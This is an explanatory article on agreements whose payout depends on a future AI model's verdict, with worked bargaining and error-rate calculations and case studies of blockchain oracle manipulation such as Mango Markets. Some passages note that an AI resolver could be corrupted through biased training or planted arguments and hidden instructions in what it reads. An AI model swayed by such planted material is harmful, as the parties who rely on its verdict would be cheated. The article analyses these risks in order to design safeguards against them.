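# Agreements and markets that depend on an advanced AI's answer

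## What is an agreement that waits for an AI's answer?

In a contingent agreement, who pays whom depends on the later answer to a stated question. Insurance is a common example. A homeowner pays a premium, and the insurer pays out if lightning strikes the house. Any such agreement needs a trusted way to find out the answer. This is easy for a burnt roof because anyone can inspect it. A few researchers have recently asked whether two parties could make the same kind of agreement about a question that nobody can settle today, and leave the answer to an AI model more capable than any that exists when they sign.

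Fin Moorhouse, a researcher at Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, sets out one detailed proposal in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). The example involves two imagined people, Ava and Ben. Ava badly wants to do the most good, but only if there are facts about how to do good, a view that philosophers call moral realism. Ben would still be morally motivated if there were no such facts. Money therefore matters much more to Ava than to Ben if moral realism is true, and both can expect to gain from a deal in which Ben pays Ava if it is true and Ava pays Ben if it is false.

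Somebody has to pronounce on which world it is. The resolver is the person, institution, mechanism or AI model whose verdict settles the question. Ava and Ben might use a wise friend whom both trust, who would tell them if she ever reached a strong conclusion, with the deal void if she never did. Moorhouse doubts that most pairs have such a friend, and open moral questions rarely get an answer firm enough to compel both sides. Hence the proposal of an AI resolver. (Ozzie Gooen had earlier suggested leaving the evaluation of today's forecasts until after artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work.)

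Ava and Ben choose a model, which may not exist yet, from a developer they both roughly trust. They agree on the wording of the question, the date when they will put it to the model, and the tests of epistemic fairness, openness and rigour that the model must pass. On that date, the model reviews intellectual progress so far, reasons about the question at length, and finds for Ava, for Ben or for neither. A finding for neither, called a null verdict, means that the question is unsettled or ill-posed, and the deal lapses.

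Moorhouse names the qualities the tests should look for but offers no test for any of them. This is a large gap, because testing for rigour in moral philosophy requires some agreement on what it looks like. The wording of the question also matters a great deal. A philosopher can accept that some moral claims are true but deny that they would be true whatever anyone thought, so the same model could give opposite answers to two questions that both sound like "is moral realism correct?" Moorhouse grants that the choice of model and prompt "becomes a negotiation", and hopes the parties can finish it before either knows the answer.

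The rule for when the AI returns the null verdict matters a lot. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) includes the prompt for one AI resolver, which must answer YES or NO, give a confidence between 0 and 1, and use its "best judgment" where the evidence is ambiguous. That is tolerable when the event has either happened or not. On moral realism, the same prompt would force a model that leans only 52 to 48 to pick a side, and that side would get the whole stake. If the model instead returned the null verdict whenever philosophers still disagreed, Ava and Ben's agreement would almost never pay either of them.

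The parties have to write down their resolution criteria, the rules that fix what counts as each answer, on what evidence and by what date. The instructions for drafting forecasting questions in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) call for the exact conditions, the date and the source that will settle the question. Drafters can easily leave one of these out. One contract on Kalshi, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens, depended on whether a particular Claude model would be "the top-ranked AI model" at 10 a.m. on April 30, 2026. The rule named no leaderboard, so *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) excluded the contract from its analysis. Rules that look complete can also fail to secure what the parties wanted. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives the example of a travel contract that requires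 a flight and a hotel but not that their dates and destinations match, so a useless trip satisfies every clause.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, commenting on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), Moorhouse's forum summary of the proposal, suggested that parties specify only the general principles of the exchange and trust wiser future actors to interpret them fairly. This avoids committing to bad wording, but it gives the resolver far more discretion, so the parties must trust it far more. Moorhouse proposes a narrower safeguard, a clause that voids the deal if an agreed future model decides that the parties conceived it poorly. That model would be judging the deal itself, which is a separate task from judging whether moral realism is true.

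### What a third party can verify

Economists have long studied a version of Ava and Ben's problem. *Contract Theory* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper on the economics prize for Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström, sets out the standard model. An agent takes an action *a*, at a cost to himself, and brings the principal who hired him a benefit π = *b*(*a*) + ε, where ε is luck. Ideally the payment *t* would depend on the action itself, *t*(*a*). The principal often cannot write that contract, because she may not see the action, the two of them may be unable to describe it fully in advance, or a court may be unable to verify it. So the contract bases payment on the benefit, *t*(π), which a court can check even though it depends on luck as well as the action. Boards tie executives' pay to the share price for the same reason.

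Ava and Ben make the same substitution. They want payment to depend on θ, whether moral realism is true. No court can verify θ, but a court can verify *v*, the verdict that a named model returned to a stated prompt on an agreed date. So they write *t*(*v*) and accept that *v* is an imperfect indicator of θ. In Moorhouse's terms, the model's conclusion becomes the resolution criterion. Their contract is therefore strictly about what a model will conclude, and it serves their purpose only so far as the model's conclusions track the truth.

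Hart's work concerns facts that both parties can see but no outsider can confirm, such as how much a supplier invested in a relationship. Critics objected that a contract could reveal such facts through a "message game", in which the parties send reports under rules designed to reward honesty. Hart and John Moore replied in 1988 that these games cannot in general produce the ideal investment if the parties are free to renegotiate afterwards. The Academy considers the theoretical debate unsettled and notes that real contracts do not contain such games. The dispute hardly matters for Ava and Ben, because a message game reveals what the parties already know, and neither of them knows whether moral realism is true. Their resolver has to supply knowledge that nobody had at signing, which is much harder than confirming facts the parties already know, the task that courts struggle with.

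Hart's constructive idea applies better here. As the Nobel organisation explains in *Popular information* (2016), a contract that cannot specify what the parties should do in some future event must specify who has the right to decide when they disagree. In Hart's models, one of the parties usually gets that right through ownership, and it strengthens that party's bargaining position. Ava and Ben cannot specify a test for moral realism, so they give the right to decide to a model that they hope has no stake in the outcome.

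A future AI could probably widen the range of conditions a contract can depend on to include ordinary judgement calls. A smart contract is a program that holds money and pays it out when coded conditions are met. It runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Such a contract might release a freelancer's fee if a file arrives before midnight, but it cannot assess whether the file is any good. For that it needs an oracle, a mechanism that supplies it with facts from outside its blockchain, as a weather feed might report rainfall to a crop-insurance contract. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes an "AI judge" as the oracle, which would read the finished work alongside the contract's constraints and return a pass or a fail. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* adds that if the parties want an assessment to stay binding, the contract can retain it and specify when new evidence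 permits a second look.

Courts may gain something similar. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) presents evidence that AI can help legal decision-makers reach the right result where a contract leaves a gap, but also raises the worry that disputes could become contests over "whose prompt won the race". That worry is fair, because when AI judgements are easy to obtain, two litigants using different models can each verify that their model gave a verdict, even if the verdicts differ. Parties can avoid this particular contest by naming a resolver in the agreement, but they then depend on a choice they made when they knew less.

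### Questions with a check and questions without one

How much a resolver has to know depends on the question. For some questions, it only has to check a record of what happened. Two parties might bet on whether the world economy will grow by more than 10 percent in any year up to 2033. In another of Moorhouse's examples, Beth might agree to pay Bill if governments have opened space resources to private ownership by 2060. The resolver can still make mistakes about which growth estimate to use or whether a 99-year lease counts as ownership, but better drafting prevents most of these mistakes, and anyone who doubts the verdict can check the same record.

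Unlike a growth figure, a mathematical conjecture may stay unsettled however much time passes. In Moorhouse's example, Ava's research relies on the "XYZ conjecture" being true and Ben's relies on its being false. They agree that whichever of them turns out to be right will pay the other, with a trusted friend as arbiter. A proof or counterexample may be extremely hard to find, but once someone finds one, other mathematicians and proof-checking software can check it line by line. The friend therefore need not be a great mathematician, and a cautious pair could let the deal lapse if no proof either way appears by the agreed date. Questions about growth figures and conjectures are checkable, meaning that once somebody gives an answer, others can confirm it by evidence or proof.

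Other questions have no accepted test. Moorhouse's possible subjects for a deal include which theory of consciousness is right, whether a person survives having their mind uploaded to a computer, and whether totalism is correct. Totalism is the view that one outcome is better than another if it contains more wellbeing in total. Whether moral realism is true belongs in the same group. A model could argue at length for a firm conclusion on any of these questions, but the parties couldn't independently confirm it. They could check its reasoning for errors and see whether other models agree, though models that learned from much the same text may agree because they share a mistake.

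The usual grounds for trusting a resolver are weaker for these uncheckable questions. Moorhouse expects AI resolvers to have some structural advantages over human ones: no personal ties to the parties, biases that outsiders may find easier to audit, and a reputation for having answered many similar questions fairly. But a resolver earns a reputation for accuracy on questions where people can find out whether it was right. The whole proposal depends heavily on whether a good record on growth figures and conjectures is much evidence that a resolver is good at philosophy. An episode of Forethought's podcast discussed whether people could even tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy, given how hard it is to evaluate philosophy beyond one's own competence. In that episode, Moorhouse was sceptical that recursive self-evaluation works as well as it would need to.

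A single deal can depend on both questions that can be checked and questions that can't. In another of Moorhouse's examples, David pays Clara if it turns out that the same resources can relieve more wild animal suffering than expected. Biologists can count animals and measure stress hormones, but there is no agreed way yet to measure whether an insect suffers at all. An uncheckable question can become checkable over the years if researchers come to accept a test for it, and a deal with a distant date is partly a bet that they will.

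### How a resolver fails

A resolver can make a mistake, someone can corrupt it, or the loser can refuse to accept its verdict. Preventing one of these failures may not prevent the others.

Even if everyone acts in good faith, the model may misread the criteria, rely on a bad source, or reason poorly about ethics. If the question can be checked, somebody will probably notice the error, and an appeal can correct it. Otherwise, a wrong verdict may look exactly like a right one, and Ben may pay Ava for a discovery that never happened.

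Corruption means someone bends the verdict on purpose. Polymarket, another prediction market, sends disputed outcomes to UMA, an oracle whose token holders vote on the answer. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) tests AI models against those votes partly because voters may be biased and the process may be open to manipulation. An AI resolver could be corrupted too, by a developer who trains it to favour one side or by a party to the deal who plants arguments in the material it reads. Accuracy on ordinary cases is weak evidence that it will resist corruption, since an attacker will wait for the case with the most money at stake.

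A party may refuse to honour even a correct and honest verdict. Ava and Ben can guard against this by putting their stakes in escrow, where a third party holds the money until the resolver decides. But escrow works only for money they already have, and many of the deals that interest Moorhouse involve wealth that would arrive only after an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. In most common-law jurisdictions, people also generally cannot assign income they expect from a contract nobody has yet made. A reader of the newsletter version, Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, noted that powerful parties have broken earlier deals many times in history. Moorhouse replies to doubts of this kind that parties may accept some chance of collapse if the terms are attractive enough. That is reasonable if everyone gets their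 stake back when a deal collapses, but less so if one side has already paid.

The remedies also conflict. Escrow with automatic payment stops the loser from refusing to pay, but it also pays out on a mistaken or bribed verdict. A right of appeal gives the parties time to catch errors and bribes, but it also lets a loser with no real complaint stall. When the question is a conjecture, an outsider can check the proof to see whether the loser has a real complaint. But if the question is whether moral realism is true, Ben may sincerely believe that the model made a mistake, and nobody can show him that it didn't.

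## Why sign before the answer is known?

Most bets come from disagreement. If Ann thinks a horse has a 60 percent chance of winning and Bob thinks it has 40 percent, each of them expects to gain 2 units from a 10-unit bet at even odds. But at least one of them is wrong about the horse's chance, and if they discussed it and agreed on 50 percent, neither would have a reason to bet. Ord (2015) notes in *Moral Trade* that a large amount of share trading also happens only because people hold different beliefs about what a stock will be worth.

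Ava and Ben can agree on the odds and both still gain, because one of them values resources more under one answer than under the other. Ord uses "moral trade" for any trade that differences in moral views make possible. In one of his examples, Victoria, a vegetarian, gives 1 percent of her income to fight global poverty, and in return Paul, who cares about poverty but not about animals, stops eating meat. Both think the world is better for it. Either can leave at any time, and they check on each other by asking once a year. Ava and Ben's deal, by contrast, has to be binding, because the loser will want to leave as soon as the verdict arrives.

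Different attitudes to risk can produce the same kind of gain. In an example from Forethought, Annie and Bob will each have 100 units if the future turns out rich and 10 if it turns out poor, and both think the two equally likely. Annie doesn't mind risk, so she values this prospect at its average, 55. Bob dislikes risk and would accept a guaranteed 31.6 instead. They agree that Bob will pay Annie 30 if the future is rich and she will pay him 8 if it is poor. Annie's average rises to 66, and Bob now values his prospect as much as a guaranteed 35.5.

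### Ava and Ben in numbers

Moorhouse works through a moral version in the appendix to the Forethought paper. The question is whether totalism is correct, and Ava and Ben both put the chance at 10 percent. Ava thinks each unit of resources does 100 times as much good if totalism is correct. Ben has no strong moral view and values a unit equally either way. Both are risk-neutral, and each will hold 50 units whatever the answer. Without a deal, Ava's expected value is 0.1 × 100 × 50 + 0.9 × 50 = 545, and Ben's is 50.

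Now Ben promises Ava all 50 of his units if totalism is correct, and she promises him 6 of hers if it isn't. Ava will hold 100 units in the first case and 44 in the second, so her expected value is 0.1 × 100 × 100 + 0.9 × 44 = 1,039.6. Ben will hold nothing in the first case and 56 in the second, so his expected value is 0.9 × 56 = 50.4.

Ben barely gains because 6 units is close to the least he could accept. He gives up 50 units in a state with a 10 percent chance, so to break even he needs 50 × 0.1/0.9, or about 5.6, in the other state. Ava could promise him far more. Even if she promised all 50 of her units, she would still expect 1,000, and Ben would expect 90. A deal can help both of them, but how they share the gain depends on how well each bargains.

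Ava can at most double what she holds if totalism is correct, because Ben has only 50 units to sell. In a large market of people who don't share her concern, she could do much better by selling everything she would hold if totalism is false. At fair odds each of those units buys nine in the other state, so she would hold 500 units if totalism is correct and nothing if it isn't. Her expected value would be 0.1 × 100 × 500 = 5,000, about 9.2 times what she started with. Moorhouse gives the general multiple as

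m / (qm + 1 − q)

where q is the probability of the high-stakes state and m is how many times more Ava values a unit there. The top line is her value per unit after she has moved everything into that state, and the bottom line is her value per unit before. As m grows, the 1 − q stops mattering, the two m's cancel, and the multiple approaches 1/q. With q at 10 percent, the limit is ten. Someone who moves all her wealth into a one-in-ten state ends up with ten times as much there, and caring more about that state doesn't buy her any more of it.

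Other people who share Ava's values benefit from her deal as if they had made it themselves. Moorhouse suggests that many of them might therefore each agree to shift a little, though any one could hold out for better terms.

### What a mistaken resolver does to the price

These figures assume that the resolver is never wrong. The rest of this sub-section extends Forethought's example with this reference's own calculations. Suppose the resolver gives the wrong answer with probability e, whichever answer is true. The payments follow the verdict, so Ben keeps his units only if the verdict goes against totalism. That happens with probability 0.9(1 − e) + 0.1e, or 0.9 − 0.8e. He holds 56 units in that case and none otherwise, so his expected holding is 56 × (0.9 − 0.8e) = 50.4 − 44.8e. He began with 50, so an error rate of only 0.9 percent eliminates his expected gain.

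Ava can restore the deal by paying more. In the table below, the fair payment is the amount that leaves Ben exactly as well off as he would be without a deal.

| Error rate | Chance the verdict favours Ava | Fair payment to Ben | Ava's expected value | Share of verdicts for Ava that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 5.6 | 1,040 | 100% |
| 1% | 10.8% | 6.1 | 1,034 | 92% |
| 10% | 18% | 11.0 | 980 | 50% |
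| 25% | 30% | 21.4 | 863 | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 50 | 545 | 10% |

At a 10 percent error rate, the fair payment roughly doubles, but Ava still keeps most of her gain. At 50 percent, the verdict is no better than chance, so she gains nothing.

The last column shows why false positives matter so much when a state is unlikely. Suppose the true answer is yes for 10 of 100 such questions. A resolver that errs a tenth of the time returns a correct yes on 9 of those 10 and a false yes on 9 of the other 90, so half of its yes verdicts are false.

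False positives and false negatives hurt different people. A false positive takes 50 units from Ben when totalism is false, and he bears the loss if the price ignores error. If the resolver made only false positives, at a 10 percent rate, the fair payment would rise to 11.7. Ava would still reach 1,040, because the units she won by mistake would offset the larger payment. A false negative leaves Ava without Ben's units when totalism is true, the only case where she badly wants them. If the resolver made only false negatives, at the same rate, the fair payment would drop to 4.9, but Ava would reach only about 986.

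So Ava and Ben can price error if they can estimate how often it happens. If Ben thinks the rate is equally likely to be zero or 20 percent, he can charge as if it were 10 percent. He can also ask for a margin, since Ava has so much to gain. If he feared an error rate of 25 percent and demanded 21.4 units when the true rate was 10 percent, Ava would still expect about 961 units.

It is worse if only one of them knows the rate. If Ava knows it is 10 percent and Ben believes it is zero, he accepts 6 units and expects 50.4, when his true expectation is 45.9. *The Insurance Is the Lemon* models the same problem in lending. A loan contract can share risk only by tying payments to an imperfect index of what has happened, such as a house price index. Lenders know how accurate the index is and borrowers don't, so borrowers have reason to suspect any contract that lenders offer them. Ava's developer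 friends might similarly know things about how a model tends to answer that Ben doesn't. Ben could compare the model's past verdicts with the correct answers on checkable questions, but nobody can do that for totalism.

Mistakes reduce Ava's expected value more in the large market, where she spends her whole stake on claims that pay out if the verdict is yes. At a 10 percent error rate, each claim costs 0.18 instead of 0.10, so she can buy about 278 instead of 500, and her expected value falls from 5,000 to about 2,525. She can't avoid this problem by choosing a less likely state with a higher 1/q. As q shrinks, the multiple levels off at (1 − e)/e, which is 9 at the same error rate. A thousandfold gain on a one-in-a-thousand moral possibility would need a resolver that is wrong far less often than once in a thousand cases.

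A null verdict does much less damage than a wrong one. Suppose the resolver decides only one time in five, whichever answer is true, but is always right when it does. At the fair price, Ava would keep a fifth of her gain and expect about 644, and Ben would lose nothing. This is a good reason to let the resolver abstain when it is unsure, even if most deals then lapse.

### Why the opportunity closes

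Ava and Ben can't agree on a price once everyone knows whether totalism is true. Ben's promise to pay if totalism is true is worth nothing if everyone knows it is false, so Ava won't give anything for it. If everyone knows it is true, Ava would love to have his 50 units, but she can offer him only a payment due if totalism is false, which he would never receive.

Economists know this effect from insurance. According to *The Two Faces of Information*, public information helps people prepare for shocks on their own but makes it harder to trade the risk with others. In that model, when trading risk works better than preparing alone, public information can leave society worse off even if it is free and exact.

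The gain from signing can shrink before the answer is final. In Forethought's example, the United States and China each have an even chance of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the rival cannot resist. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Each power cares equally about every tenfold increase, so it values its gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units. Guaranteeing each of them 100 leaves a surplus of 9,800 units to divide. If both come to think that one side has a 90 percent chance, the surplus falls to 6,016, and at 99 percent it falls to 879. News that favours either side shrinks the surplus if the odds were even. Moorhouse proves that the expected surplus can only fall from any starting odds, as long as both sides update rationally on the same evidence. The leader may still want to wait for a stronger bargaining position, but the weaker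 side can offer it a larger share to sign now.

Ava and Ben have less reason to hurry. With a faultless resolver and a fair price, Ava's gain is 4,950 times the smaller of q and 1 − q (again this reference's own calculation). When q is 10 percent, that is 495. Suppose that after a year of reading, they would both put the chance at either 5 or 15 percent, with equal likelihood. Her expected gain is still 495, so they lose nothing by waiting. Waiting reduces the expected gain if the news could move their estimate past 50 percent, and eliminates it if the news settles the question. They can take some time to reflect before signing, though they would have to guess how suddenly an AI might produce an answer.

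A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* disputes that anyone must sign early. The commenter suggests that some kinds of agents could think matters through afterwards and then pay whatever they would have agreed to beforehand. For example, an insurance company would pay everyone whose house burned down, and everyone else would pay the company a little, though nobody had signed a policy. People with a strong sense of fairness might do this. But the plan relies on the loser paying voluntarily after the answer is known, and the commenter concedes that not all agents may have the skill in time. A signed agreement is useful because Ben doesn't have to rely on Ava being willing to pay without one.

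### Can people sign such deals wisely?

The loser of a fair bet may wish he had never made it, but that alone is no argument against betting. Forethought describes a different kind of regret, in which someone realizes he reasoned badly when he signed, whatever the outcome. He might sell a claim on future resources because he can't imagine needing them, then discover many uses for them. Societies already stop children from marrying or taking on debt for much the same reason. Mistakes could also be harder to repair after an intelligence explosion if people could no longer earn back their losses by working.

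Telling bad reasoning from bad luck can be very hard. In 2017 the baseball player Fernando Tatis Jr., then 18, took $2 million from a firm called Big League Advance in return for 10 percent of his future major-league earnings. Four years later he signed a $340 million contract, which entitles the firm to $34 million, according to Front Office Sports' *Padres Star Fernando Tatis on Hook for Millions After Legal Setback* (2026). He now calls the deal predatory. Yet, ignoring the years of delay, $2 million was a fair price for a tenth of his earnings if his expected earnings were $20 million. An 18-year-old prospect may never reach the major leagues, so his later success doesn't show that he chose badly.

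#### Caps

Moorhouse's most robust safeguard is a cap that would stop anyone from staking more than, say, 10 percent of their eventual claim on future resources. Tatis's contract would have met that limit, since it left him with $306 million of his $340 million. A cap of that size keeps a bad decision from ruining someone, but it doesn't make the price fair.

The cap would also reduce Ava's expected gain. If Ben may promise only 5 of his 50 units, her gain falls by about nine tenths, from about 495 to about 50. She could recover most of the loss by finding nine people in Ben's position and buying 5 units from each. With her own stake capped at 5 units, she would hold 95 units if totalism is correct and 45 if it isn't, and her expected value would be about 990. A cap therefore suits a broad market much better than a deal between two people.

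A cap on how much each person can sell also doesn't stop power from concentrating among a few people. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling through hyperinflation, knew little about shares, and sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, which left a small number of insiders extremely rich. If everyone could sell a tenth of their claim on the future, a few well-informed buyers could still gather nearly a tenth of everything. Moorhouse also mentions capping what any one person may own, which addresses this problem more directly.

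#### Tests of understanding

Another proposal is to let people sign only if they can show they understand the stakes and the terms. Ideally the test would also screen for good judgement. Moorhouse admits that people disagree about how strict such a test should be, as they already do for organ donation and euthanasia.

A test might catch people who misread the terms, but people can understand a deal and still not notice that the other side has better advice. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees. In two of four parallel markets, the company randomly gave each person either its strongest model at the time or a much smaller one. The stronger model sold the same item for $3.64 more on average, and the median price was $12. It sold one broken bicycle for $65, while the smaller model sold it to the same buyer for $38. Yet people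 rated their deals about equally fair whichever model had represented them, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. These were volunteers trading cheap goods whose worth they could judge. A claim that pays out if totalism is true would be much harder to value, so I expect people would notice a bad price even less often.

Some parties may know more about the answer itself. According to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, which cites Wired, OpenAI fired an employee who had allegedly used confidential information to bet on prediction markets. Staff at an AI developer might similarly see how an unreleased model answers moral questions before Ben does. A test that Ben passes does not protect him from them. He would be safer if the deal barred people with early access to the model, or if both parties signed before anyone had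 trained it.

#### Voiding clauses

Courts can already release someone from a contract on grounds such as duress, mistake or gross unfairness, but poor judgement alone is rarely enough. Moorhouse suggests letting an impartial judge void a deal if one party had seriously misjudged it, given what they could have known at the time. Moorhouse would let parties choose whether to include a clause allowing this, but a law could also require it.

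This reply goes furthest in principle, because it can undo a bad deal instead of only limiting it. But the judge of the clause is a second resolver, which can also make mistakes. Ben also has much more reason than Ava to claim that he hadn't understood the deal, because on the original terms voiding a deal he had lost would save him 50 units, while she would save only 6. If the judge sometimes confuses his regret with a real mistake, Ava loses Ben's units in the state for which she made the deal. In the comments on Moorhouse's forum summary, Cotton-Barratt raises the idea of leaving the terms themselves to wiser future actors, which would give such a judge even more chances to make mistakes.

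The timing of the clause matters too. In May 2026, a court upheld Tatis's contract and the arbitrator's award against him (Times of San Diego, 2026). The judge didn't decide whether the deal had been lawful under California's lending rules. She held that he should have raised that challenge before the arbitration began. His lawyer expects to appeal. Ava and Ben may learn that their deal was foolish only through the same burst of intellectual progress that produces the verdict. Their clause therefore has to let them act on that knowledge after the verdict, and they would need to hold back the money until the deadline for a challenge had passed.

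#### Staking a moral mistake

Moorhouse thinks these deals could do good beyond the parties, because they tend to give more resources to people whose moral view turns out to be true. That depends heavily on the resolver's accuracy. At a 10 percent error rate, half of the verdicts that give Ben's 50 units to Ava would come when totalism is false. Ava may also be wrong about how much more good a unit does if totalism is true. If it in fact does no more good, she loses only 0.4 units in expectation from the original deal, but in the large market she would have a 90 percent chance of ending up with nothing.

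The arithmetic also works as well for a fanatic as for Ava. Anyone who cares intensely about an unlikely doctrine can buy up to 1/q times their wealth in the world where a resolver endorses it. Moorhouse proposes limits on how winners may use their gains, such as a ban on building weapons. That would block some of the worst outcomes, but a voiding clause helps little if the model that judges it makes the same moral mistake. Moorhouse would introduce deals gradually and considers those staked in present wealth relatively safe. Starting with those seems right, because people can see what they would lose by staking part of what they already own, while hardly anyone today can picture what a tenth of their share of the stars would be worth.

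## What do smart-contract oracle failures teach?

Ava and Ben's figures allow for an honest mistake, but not for someone paying to change the verdict. Developers of decentralised finance (DeFi), the lending and trading services built on blockchains, have faced that danger for years. Their services depend on questions far easier than whether moral realism is true, often just the price of a token, yet attackers have taken hundreds of millions of dollars by manipulating the answers.

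Every computer that maintains a blockchain runs each contract for itself, and all of them must reach the same result. A crop-insurance contract therefore can't get rainfall data directly from a weather service, as an ordinary program would. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* explains that an outside service may return different answers at different times, and the computers would then calculate different payouts for the farmer. An oracle avoids this by writing the rainfall figure to the blockchain, where every computer reads the same number.

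That secures agreement on the figure, but the figure may still be wrong. *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (Buterin, 2015) compares two cases. In the first, the true answer is B, and 80 percent of the people reporting to the oracle say so while 20 percent lie. In the second, the true answer is A, but 80 percent have taken bribes to report B. The ledger's record is the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only the ledger can tell them apart.

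### Price feeds and the Mango Markets loss

Chainlink, the dominant oracle network, guards against a bad reporter by having many operators separately fetch a figure from outside the blockchain. The network combines their reports into one number that contracts can read. Operators also put down deposits, under a scheme meant to make the bribe needed to corrupt the network grow faster than the deposits. This design works best for prices, temperatures and sports scores, which have official sources.

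Adding more reporters doesn't help if they all accurately report a bad price. Chainlink's *Market Manipulation vs Oracle Exploits* warns that an oracle can work properly while someone manipulates the market it reports on. This happened in October 2022 to Mango Markets, a trading platform whose oracle averaged the price of the MNGO token across three exchanges. The CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, lists the alleged sums in its *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2023).

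The trader Avraham Eisenberg put $5 million into each of two anonymous accounts. Using borrowed money, he took a $19 million position in one account that would gain if MNGO rose, and the opposite position in the other. He then spent half an hour buying MNGO on all three exchanges. Few people traded the token, and on one exchange about $75,000 of purchases raised its price from 4 cents to 45. On Mango the price rose from 4 cents to 54. His winning position appeared to be worth over $200 million, and the platform let him borrow $114 million against it, nearly everything it had to lend. When he stopped buying, MNGO fell to about 2 cents and the collateral became almost worthless. He later returned about $67 million and kept about $47 million, according to the CFTC (2023).

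A jury convicted Eisenberg of fraud and market manipulation in 2024, but the judge overturned the verdict in May 2025. According to WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), the judge accepted that Eisenberg had manipulated the price but found that prosecutors had not shown that the commodities offences took place in New York, where they brought the case. On the wire fraud charge, the judge found no false statement, because Mango had no rule against manipulation and no formal requirement to repay a loan. Prosecutors have appealed. Their brief cites a user guide that told borrowers to pay interest and keep their accounts healthy, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*.

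Mango's users would have been better off with a written ban on tampering, whoever wins the appeal. Ava and Ben should include one, even if software holds their stakes. Gensyn's *The Prediction Markets We Were Promised*, a guide from a blockchain and AI company, adds that the rules for reporting and disputing an answer need to be set before anyone takes a position. Otherwise people are also betting on how the platform will behave under pressure.

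#### Would a better average have helped?

Using the median price would not have fixed Mango's problem, which was that all three markets were thin. A median ignores a single extreme price, but prices on the three exchanges reached 13, 45 and 91 cents, and the median of 45 cents was still eleven times the starting price.

In general, the best average depends on what an attacker has to pay for. Hernando-Veciana (2025), in *From Means to Medians*, separates a fixed cost for each price the attacker changes from a variable cost that rises with the size of the distortion. Suppose five exchanges all quote 100, and an attacker wants to raise the average by 10. If he pays only a fixed fee per exchange, the median is more secure, because he has to change three prices to raise it but can raise the mean by pushing one price to 150. If he pays no fee but each distortion costs the square of its size, the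 mean is more secure. Raising it costs at least 500, because the cheapest way is to move all five prices by 10, while raising the median takes only three distortions of 10, which cost 300. When both kinds of cost matter, Hernando-Veciana finds that a trimmed mean, which drops the extremes and averages the rest, does best.

The same choice would arise for a panel of AI models that each gave a probability that moral realism is true. A hidden instruction that fools a model is probably about as hard to write whether it moves the answer by 5 points or by 50, which would favour the median.

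#### How much attackers have taken

Attackers may not even need their own money, because they can use a flash loan, which is borrowed and repaid within a single blockchain transaction. *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* (2020) describes how an attacker used one in February 2020 to distort the two exchanges that served as the oracle for bZx, a lending platform. The distortion made sUSD, a dollar-linked token, appear to be worth about two and a half times as much ether (Ethereum's currency) as before. The attacker pledged sUSD as collateral, borrowed ether against the false price, and made about $635,000 for a transaction fee of $119.

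*SoK* (2022), a survey of 181 DeFi incidents, found that attacks on price oracles were the most frequent type, at 15 percent. *Price is Only the Symptom* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 276 attacks from October 2020 to March 2026, with total losses of $524 million. Besides oracle attacks, that count also includes cases where the attacker corrupted a platform's internal accounts, which then produced a false price. For oracle manipulation alone, Hernando-Veciana cites an estimate by the analytics firm Chainalysis of $403.2 million across 41 attacks in 2022. The two totals come from different lists of cases, so the difference between them doesn't measure the losses from other kinds of attack.

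The attacks have continued. The largest recent one listed by Wu and colleagues cost the trading platform GMX $42 million in July 2025. They also tested seven detection methods on the real attacks, and the best caught only 50.4 percent.

An attacker can corrupt the price report without manipulating the market. According to Carbon DeFi's *Exploits Targeting External Dependencies Have Cost DeFi Over $630 Million in 2026* (2026), someone used authorised credentials in July 2026 to send false prices to a platform called Ostium, and took about $24 million. Someone could attack Ava and Ben's deal in the same way, by forging the message that carries the model's verdict to the escrow account.

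### Accept the answer unless someone objects

Many questions have no price feed. UMA, the oracle that Polymarket uses, handles them by accepting an answer unless someone objects. A person proposes an answer and posts a bond, which they lose if the answer turns out to be wrong. Anyone may then dispute the answer during a challenge period of two hours to two days. If nobody does, the contract pays out based on that answer.

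Disputed questions go to a vote of UMA token holders, weighted by how many tokens each holds. Voters submit sealed votes and reveal them later, so nobody can copy a vote while the poll is open. The process takes two to four days, and voters on the losing side forfeit some of their tokens. People dispute only about 1.5 percent of proposals, which keeps the system cheap, but *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* puts the trading volume in disputed Polymarket markets at about $972 million. It also warns that a few large holders could decide an outcome if voting power is concentrated or few people vote.

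A low dispute rate suggests that answers about who won a football match are correct, because anyone who noticed a false one could easily profit by disputing it. It would be much weaker evidence that an answer about moral realism is correct. Suppose each side posts $1,000 and the winner takes both bonds. A challenger with no other stake should object only if she thinks she is more likely than not to win the vote. Even if she is sure the proposed answer is false, she may stay silent because she expects the voters to accept it.

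### Paying voters to agree

UMA's vote resembles an older proposal called SchellingCoin, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that people who can't communicate often coordinate by choosing the most obvious option. In the version Buterin describes, anyone can join by buying the system's currency and locking some up as a deposit. Someone pays a fee to ask a question, and the members vote for A or B, with larger deposits counting for more. Those who voted with the majority share the fee, and the others get nothing. The prediction market Augur, which Hernando-Veciana cites as a well-known opinion-based oracle, also relies on token holders to report outcomes, and they can lose tokens for backing the losing one.

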